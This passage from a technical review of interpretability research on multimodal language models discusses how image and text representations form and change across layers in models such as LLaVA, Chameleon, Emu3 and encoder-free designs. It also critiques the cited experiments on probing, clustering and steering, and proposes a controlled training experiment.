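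The higher score for facts is less informative because the hidden state at a fact's first token starts from that token's own input vector, which gives facts an advantage at this position. A probe might also still identify the template when the template score is near 0.

Clear groups also did not guarantee correct answers. At low diversity, the states grouped by fact about as well as at high diversity, but the model often failed to produce the fact's partner in a new template. The model did not reliably use the fact at the position where its partner belonged, even though the fact was easy to identify at another position.

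To find the cause of such failures, Behnia and colleagues transplanted parts of a model trained at a diversity of 0.9 into new models, then trained the remaining parts at 0.1. This test used templates that also differed in their filler patterns. The table shows recall of facts in new templates after 10,000 of 30,000 training steps.

| Parts from the high-diversity model | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
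| None | 47.6% |
| Input vectors | 5.4% |
| Output matrix | 60.0% |
| Input vectors and output matrix | 88.8% |
| Both, plus attention patterns | 96.3% |

Good input vectors alone made recall worse at this stage, but combining them with a good output matrix nearly doubled it. Low diversity therefore affected more than one depth. Retraining only the output matrix on diverse data also helped little, which suggests that low diversity had harmed the last-layer states.

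It is unknown whether the same happens in a large model trained on photographs. Real scenes do not follow a fixed list of templates, and a visual token has no vocabulary entry that identifies its object from the start.

### The dominant language in the middle layers

Some evidence about the middle layers of full-sized models comes from comparing languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that these layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the inputs are text, code, images or sound. If one language dominates the training data, the researchers expect these shared states to lie near that language's words.

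They tested this with the logit lens on text models. Llama-3 was trained mostly on English. When it processed Chinese text, its states after about layer 17 favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word, until the order reversed around layer 31. When Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, had no clearly dominant language in its middle layers.

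BLOOM still gave English sentences and their Chinese translations similar states in the middle layers. The mix of languages in the training data may therefore determine which words lie nearest to the shared states, rather than whether shared states form. But the models also differ in other ways, including their tokenisers. Training the same model on different language mixes would be a stronger test.

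A related pattern appeared in code. At commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and", while its final layers favoured the actual next token.

For images, Wu and colleagues ran three main tests on LLaVA-7B:

- They compared 1,000 photographs with their captions. In the middle layers, matching pairs had slightly more similar states than mismatched ones.
- They showed the model plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the logit lens ranked the correct colour word first for just over 20% of patches.
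- They measured the probability of words for the objects in a picture. Nouns from the matching caption scored higher than nouns from another caption, and the correct label for a patch scored higher than a random label.

Image states are near English words in these results, but this doesn't show that English-dominated training is the cause, because the tests did not include a LLaVA trained mainly on another language. The depth at which this happens is also uncertain, since the logit lens can miss meaning that other lenses detect in earlier layers.

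Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared states affect a model's output, but their image experiment used Chameleon-7B instead of LLaVA. They showed the model pictures with two colours and replaced the hidden states for one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus that for the old one. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the unaltered one. The success rate varied with the layer where the replacement began, and at the best starting layer it was above 80% across 48 cases.

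This shows that Chameleon can use a word vector in place of an image state. It is weaker evidence that image states normally take this form, because the researchers held the replacement constant through all later layers. Chameleon's individual patches had also matched their labels poorly in the logit-lens test.

The results for text and code were mixed. Adding a vector based on the English words "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 Python function calls as intended. Adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3's states raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 for Spanish text and from 0.178 to 0.179 for Chinese text. Both increases were smaller than the standard deviation across runs, so they are weak evidence that English words can steer other languages.

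### How fine-tuning changes concepts

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues compared groups of hidden states in LLaVA before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies on descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. As in the concept dictionaries for "dog", they collected states linked to a word in each model's captions, then used k-means to group them into 20 concepts per model.

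To see how fine-tuning had changed a concept, they matched it with the closest concept in the fine-tuned model and compared the words the logit lens returned for each. Some concepts kept most of their words, while others changed almost completely. After training on places, concepts for "bus" gained words such as "District" and "Crossing".

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the new concepts by shifting the old ones. If *u* is an old concept, *aₘ* is the original state for image *m* and *bₘ* is its state after fine-tuning, then for the *n* images in that concept

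shifted concept = *u* + (1/*n*) Σ (*bₘ* − *aₘ*)

Most shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned concepts than the original ones did. The formula helps explain why. In k-means, *u* is the average of the *aₘ*, so these terms cancel:

shifted concept = (1/*n*) Σ *bₘ*

The shifted concept is therefore the average new state of the images that formed the group before fine-tuning. This average exactly matches a new concept if fine-tuning moves all the states but keeps the same images together, and the match gets worse if the images regroup. Partial recovery thus suggests that fine-tuning kept some groups intact.

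For fine-tuning on colours, recovery was better when the images in a concept moved in similar directions (correlation 0.65). Suppose three images move by (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average shift is (2, 0), and their individual shifts have an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with it, so the images are likely to stay together.

Fine-tuning can move nearly all states in a common direction, as a change of prompt did in Gemma. A useful control would therefore add the same shift to every concept. If this recovered the new concepts as well as a separate shift for each one, we would learn little about individual concepts from the separate shifts.

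This study comes close to testing whether training data shape the groups inside a multimodal model, since it changes the data and examines the resulting concepts. But its main comparison uses states from one chosen layer, so it doesn't show at which layers the groups change. The three datasets also differ in more than how often particular objects or combinations appear.

### A direct test in a multimodal model

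These studies give only indirect evidence that training data shape the groups at each depth of a multimodal model. None of them trains a multimodal model on controlled versions of its data and compares the resulting clusters at every layer. *From Recovery to Drop-off* compares every layer of a multimodal model before and after further training, but it uses probes rather than clusters.

Researchers could run a direct test on LLaVA-1.5-7B by adding photographs of 20 dog breeds to its training data and making three separate comparisons:

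| What differs between two versions of the data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Which ten breeds have 1,000 photographs each and which ten have 10 | The total number of photographs |
| Whether each breed appears in one setting or in many | The number of photographs of each breed |
| Whether captions name the breed or only use the word "dog" | The photographs |

In the frequency comparison, each breed is common in one version and rare in the other. Each breed is compared with itself, so differences in how hard breeds are to recognise don't distort the result. The comparison of settings adapts the diversity experiment to photographs. The comparison of captions tests support-set theory's prediction that breeds move closer together in the last layer when their captions share the word "dog".

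Training each version from three random starts would take 18 runs. Researchers would then ask every model the same question about the same new photographs, which would show each breed equally often in each setting. At every layer, they would record the hidden states of the visual tokens, the question tokens and the last position. They would calculate silhouette scores and the ARI by breed and by setting, and train new linear probes to check whether less information can be read when the groups are weaker.

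The photographs used for clustering must be the same for every model, because the choice of inputs can affect the results even when the model is unchanged. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) fitted concept dictionaries to the output of models such as CLIP, using different mixtures of images and text. The mixture affected how many image and text concepts they found.

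Rarely used concepts also varied greatly between random starts. The similarity between dictionaries was 0.16 across all 4,096 concepts, but 0.92 for the 512 used most. Small groups that appear in only one run should therefore carry little weight in an experiment on LLaVA.

If two models are trained on different data, the layer where their hidden states first differ would help locate the effect of the data. If visual tokens form different groups at the input, the cause must be the projector, because both models use the same frozen vision encoder. If the visual tokens match but the last position differs only in late layers, the data probably changed how the model selects the next token. Differences that begin at the question tokens in the middle layers would suggest that the data changed how the model combines the picture with the question.

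Training another set of models with the language model frozen would show how much the projector can do alone. Even then, the experiment would test only the image-and-text stage of training, because CLIP and Vicuna would already have learned about dogs from their own data. Testing the effect of those data would require training a smaller model from scratch.

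## How the pattern changes with the model's design

Most of the evidence that hidden states represent first the image, then the answer, then the output word comes from models built like LLaVA, which combine a vision encoder with a language model trained on text. Other models take in the image at many layers, are trained on images and text from the start, or have no vision encoder.

### Injecting the image at many layers

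*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* compares three designs, using the same training data, vision encoder and number of visual tokens for each:

1. Input placement, as in LLaVA.
2. Gated cross-attention. Only text enters the input, and extra blocks between the layers let it read the image. Each block adds tanh(*α*) · *c* to a text state, where *c* is what the block reads from the image and *α* is a number learned for that block. Since *α* starts at 0 and tanh(0) = 0, the image has no effect when training begins.
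3. Key-value injection. Again, only text enters the input, but the ordinary attention in each layer can also read a set of image vectors supplied to that layer.

The designs differ in where the image vector *z* at layer *ℓ* comes from:

- Input placement: *z*(*ℓ*) = *z*(*ℓ*−1) + what layer *ℓ* adds
- Both injection designs: *z*(*ℓ*) = *P*(*ℓ*)(encoder output)

Here *P*(*ℓ*) is a separate projector for layer *ℓ*. In the injection designs, the image vectors at layer 20 do not depend on layer 19. They also never attend to one another inside the language model.

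In the study's principal-component plots of models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the image and text cones merged by the last layers with input placement but stayed apart at every depth with either form of injection.

The formulas suggest that image and text states merge with input placement because the same attention and feed-forward weights add to both at every layer, so both can build up components in the same directions. An injected vector, by contrast, only has to be useful to the layer that uses it, and no layer moves it towards text. The merging may have little to do with understanding the picture, because the last layers prepare every position, including the visual ones, to predict a word.

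Input placement gave the best results overall. Key-value injection came close, and gated cross-attention was well behind, with the largest gaps on video and on reading text in images. All the models trained for the same number of passes through the data, but input placement uses more computation per pass, so the gaps might be smaller if all the models used the same amount of computation.

To find out where fine detail matters, the researchers removed the sharpest differences between neighbouring visual tokens in one quarter of the layers at a time. Performance fell most in the input-placement models, especially on text and charts when the researchers filtered the two middle quarters. The comparison with injection models is uneven, because those models give the next layers fresh copies of the image, while detail filtered out of a visual token is also missing in later layers. But this cannot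 explain why filtering the middle quarters did more damage than filtering the first, so the result is decent evidence that the middle layers handle fine detail in the input-placement models.

Middle layers are important in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger injection model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how Llama 3.2 combines features from several layers of its vision encoder and feeds them to cross-attention layers spaced evenly through the language model. Its developers kept the language model's own weights frozen during multimodal training. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* reports that keeping only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 gave 103.5% of the full model's average score, while keeping only the others gave 39.5%. This range is too wide to show exactly where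 the model uses the image, but the result suggests that the middle layers can matter most even when visual tokens never pass through the language model.

### Models trained on images and text from the start

In some models, image information reaches the text mainly through a single position. In *The Narrow Gate* (2024, later revised), Serra, Ortu and colleagues studied Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) and Emu3 (8 billion). Both models learned from images and text from the start and can generate either. They represent an image as a sequence of discrete codes for small areas, without an encoder trained to match images with captions. A marker after the codes signals the end of the image.

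Serra and colleagues compared Chameleon and Emu3 with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U, which are all built on language models trained on text. In LLaVA-OneVision, the cosine similarity between image and text states rose from 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. In Chameleon it stayed below 0.1, and in Emu3 it fell from 0.2 to 0. When the researchers clustered the states, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image states or only text states.

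They then blocked attention at every layer from text to either the marker or the image tokens before it. Higher scores are better, but the scales for questions and captions differ.

| Model | What text cannot read | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (COCO) | Captions (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
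| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Losing the marker does more damage than losing all the image tokens in Chameleon, but makes almost no difference in LLaVA-OneVision. Emu3 falls in between, since its captions depend more on the marker but its answers depend more on the image tokens. The marker comes before the question, so its summary of the picture can't depend on what the user will ask. A general summary may be enough for a caption but miss the detail needed to answer a question.

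The score of 0.00 for LLaVA-OneVision probably overstates its dependence on the image tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* shows that the older LLaVA-1.5-7B still scores 42.4% on VQAv2 without an image, because many answers are easy to guess. A model that gets every answer wrong has probably stopped producing usable answers. Some of Chameleon's loss could have the same cause.

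Swapping hidden states between runs avoids this problem. Serra and colleagues ran each model on pictures of two different animals and replaced the marker's state in the first run with its state from the second, one layer at a time. They then had the model complete "This animal is a". At the best layers, the second animal became more probable than the first in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In both models, the effect rose sharply about 30% of the way through the layers. Earlier swaps presumably have less effect because later layers can still add information from the original picture back into the marker's state. In LLaVA-OneVision, the swap had no effect.

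Relying on attention alone would have misidentified the position that passes image information to the text. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66% to 86% of the attention from text to the image, yet its states did not group by the animal shown. Blocking this token damaged captions far less than blocking the marker.

Chameleon and Emu3 learn to rely on the marker, but their architecture does not require it. After the researchers trained them on 15,000 more examples with the marker hidden from text, the models performed nearly as well without it as with it. Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors create the bottleneck: learning to generate images, training on both images and text from scratch, and using low-level image codes. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but show no bottleneck, so learning to generate images is not enough to create one. The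 comparison cannot separate the effects of the other two factors because Chameleon and Emu3 share both.

Later work also found that sharing more of a network between images and text does not necessarily make their hidden states more similar. *TorchUMM* (2026) compared models that both understand and generate images. OmniGen2, the least unified of these by design, had the closest match between image and text states.

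### Models without a vision encoder

LLaVA-1.5's early layers may have little recognition left to do because its encoder has done most of it. Studying models without an encoder is one way to test this. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined two such models, Gemma-4 12B (48 layers) and Inkling-Small (42 layers). Gemma-4 12B converts each 48-by-48-pixel patch into a visual token with a single matrix multiplication. Inkling-Small uses a small network on 40-by-40-pixel patches.

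In Gemma-4 12B, text comes before the image, so visual tokens can attend to the text. But up to layer 12, the visual tokens related to one another in nearly the same way whether the caption matched the image, was unrelated or was absent. After that, the caption's effect grew rapidly.

The researchers then processed the image, sound and question separately up to a chosen layer and joined them there. They tested this on 1,142 questions that require both the image and the sound. Joining the inputs as late as layer 12 left accuracy near the usual 40.4% for Gemma-4 12B and 43.8% for Inkling-Small. Joining them after layer 12 lowered accuracy to as low as 25% (chance level) in Gemma-4 12B and about 37% in Inkling-Small.

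These results suggest that the first 12 layers do much of what an encoder would do. But most layers in both models let a token attend only to nearby tokens. Among Gemma-4 12B's first 12 layers, only layers 6 and 12 let it attend to the whole sequence. Image and text might therefore stay separate partly because they have few chances to interact.

The early layers also encode images less well than specialised encoders do. Gemma-4 12B's visual states at layer 10 averaged 58.4 on ten tests of classifying and grouping images, compared with 73.6 for a small SigLIP 2 model and 70.1 for a small DINOv2 model.

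This ability seems to take a lot of training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) follows an encoder-free model from 1 billion to 40 billion training tokens. The model's average loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52, but replacing the images with a uniform one never raised the loss by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from learning to predict text. Released models such as Gemma-4 12B do use the layout of the image.

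Inkling-Small also resembles Chameleon in one respect. After layer 12, its image, sound and question inputs still had little effect on each other's tokens, but they strongly affected the tokens that mark the boundaries between inputs. Harwath and colleagues conclude that the model stores combined information mainly at those boundaries. They did not block attention to the boundary tokens, so it is unclear how much the answers depend on them.

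### Where adding a concept has the most effect

Different concepts may also affect a model's output at different depths. To test this, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added concepts to hidden states one layer at a time. For the concept "cat", they took 100 pairs of pictures, one with a cat and one without, and averaged the difference between the last position's states:

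*v*(*ℓ*) = (1/100) Σ (*h*(with cat, *ℓ*) − *h*(without cat, *ℓ*))

They then added *v*(*ℓ*) at layer *ℓ* while the model described an unrelated picture. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each new description mentioned or reflected the concept, and calculated a success rate from these judgments. They also scored each description's text similarity to the concept and took the layer with the highest score as the layer of strongest effect.

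The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision families. The table averages the results over all six, except in the last column, which covers only Gemma 3. Evenness is 1 if the effect is equal at every layer and close to 0 if it is concentrated in very few layers.

| Kind of concept | Best success rate | Evenness of success | Evenness of similarity | Strongest layers in Gemma 3 |
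|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, such as a cat | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Two peaks, middle and final |
| Visual style | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.05 | Widely spread |
| Emotion | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.05 | Middle |
| Abstract concept, such as justice | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.04 | Late |

Deng and colleagues conclude that entities are localised while abstract concepts are spread across the network, but this contrast depends on the measure. It is clear in the success rates, but the similarity scores are concentrated for all four kinds of concept. A third measure, based on the score of the concept's word, is spread almost evenly for all four.

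Some of the differences in depth may come from the test images and prompts, which also varied with the kind of concept. Tests of entities used pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with an object removed, while tests of abstract concepts used different photographs of opposites such as peace and war. The prompt was "Describe the image concisely" for entities and "Describe the deep meaning of the image" for abstract concepts.

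The two peaks for entities fell at layers 19 and 33. Deng and colleagues compared the group of entities that peaked at each layer and found no clear difference in the meanings of their names or in their concept vectors. On average, the effect of the first group weakened after layer 19, while the effect of the second kept building until layer 33. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model uses some entities briefly and then discards them, but keeps strengthening others.

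They also argue that the differences between these curves can't be noise. But they had grouped the entities by the layer where each one peaked, so the average curves would differ at those layers even if every peak were random. Repeating the experiment with new picture pairs would show whether each entity peaks at the same layer again.

Either way, the peaks are a problem for any account that places object recognition at a single stage. If the difference in height between the peaks is due to chance, adding the vector must work about equally well at both depths for many entities. A likely reason for the two peaks is that the vector has a different effect at each depth. When it is added in the middle, later layers can still use "cat" as information about the picture. At the final layer, little or no processing remains, so the vector acts almost directly on the scores of output words. The late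 peak may therefore reflect word choice rather than object recognition, and the same could be true of the late peak for abstract concepts.

The patterns were similar in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 but differed considerably between model families. For abstract concepts, the evenness of success was 0.73 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and 0.30 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The layers that work best for a concept in one family are therefore a poor predictor of the best layers in another.

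### Comparing models by relative depth

Layer numbers mean little without the total number of layers. Layer 33 is almost the end of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, but only just past the middle of the 27B version, which has 62. Researchers therefore often divide the layer number by the total:

relative depth = *ℓ* / *L*

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* provides three measures for comparing the pattern across three models. The first is based on freezing the visual tokens for five layers and blocking text tokens from attending to them in those layers. The second is the share of an input's 30 nearest neighbours at the last position that show the same class of thing. The third is the accuracy of linear probes for the answer. Relative depth is in brackets.

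| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | InternVL2-8B (32 layers) | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing and blocking hurts most | 8 (0.25) | 12 (0.38) | 16 (0.44) |
| States group best by class | 12 (0.38) | 16 (0.50) | 20 (0.56) |
| Probe accuracy levels off | 14 (0.44) | 16 (0.50) | 20 (0.56) |

In all three models, the hidden states reflect the content of the answer before they reflect the output token. The questions used to group states by class had ten lettered options, and the letter for each class changed from one question to the next. States at the last position first grouped by class, with up to 90% of neighbours sharing a class. In later layers they regrouped by the correct letter, and the share of neighbours from the same class fell below 40%. The answer was also detectable with probes in earlier layers than with the logit lens. This is good evidence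 that the sequence from content to output token extends beyond LLaVA-1.5, at least for multiple-choice questions.

The depths still differ when expressed as a fraction of each model's total layers. InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B both have 32 layers, so this conversion cannot reduce the difference between them. Yu and Lee's reasoning stage also ends at different relative depths, 0.47 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 in Qwen2-VL.

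One reason may be that some models have an extra step in which they process the image before text tokens attend to it. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B apparently does this. Blocking its text tokens from attending to the image between layers 6 and 12 had little effect, but freezing the visual tokens in those layers as well greatly reduced performance. In LLaVA-1.5, the two interventions reduced performance at the same depth.

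Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers rescales every layer by the same factor, so it can't correct for steps that take up different shares of the network in different models. *V-SEAM* (2025) found that at the last position, the most influential attention layer is 16 in LLaVA and 13 in InstructBLIP, while the most influential feed-forward layer is 18 in LLaVA and 23 in InstructBLIP. The feed-forward layer's number is 1.1 times the attention layer's in LLaVA and 1.8 times in InstructBLIP, and dividing by the total doesn't change either ratio.

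A single relative depth can also hide gaps between important layers. *ViCA* (2026) let text tokens attend to the image only in layers 0–1, 7–11 and 14, and kept 99.5% of normal performance. The average of those layers is about 8, which doesn't show the gap between layers 1 and 7.

Relative depth usually leaves out the vision encoder. For example, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) plots LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder and language model on separate scales from 0 to 1. In LLaVA-1.5, the image passes through 23 encoder layers before it reaches the language model. If those layers are counted, layer 12 of the language model is layer 35 of 55, and its relative depth is 0.64 instead of 0.38. In Gemma-4 12B, layer 12 is the 12th layer to process the image, so by layer 12 of its language model, LLaVA-1.5 has processed the image through 23 more layers than Gemma-4 12B has.

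### Models that remain untested

Researchers outside the companies cannot record hidden states in closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it is unknown whether the same sequence appears in them. Among open models, Serra and colleagues did not study those that generate images by diffusion, or natively trained ones with higher-level, continuous image encoders. Evidence on injecting image information at many layers is also limited. The plots of image and text states come from a model with only half a billion parameters, and the tests on Llama-3.2-Vision-90B switched off large groups of layers at once.

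Evidence is missing for the later stages of processing in encoder-free models. Harwath and colleagues found where image and text begin to combine in Inkling-Small, but did not track when the answer forms at the last position or when it turns into an output word. Inkling-Small is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward weights. They do not report whether images and text use different weights at different depths.
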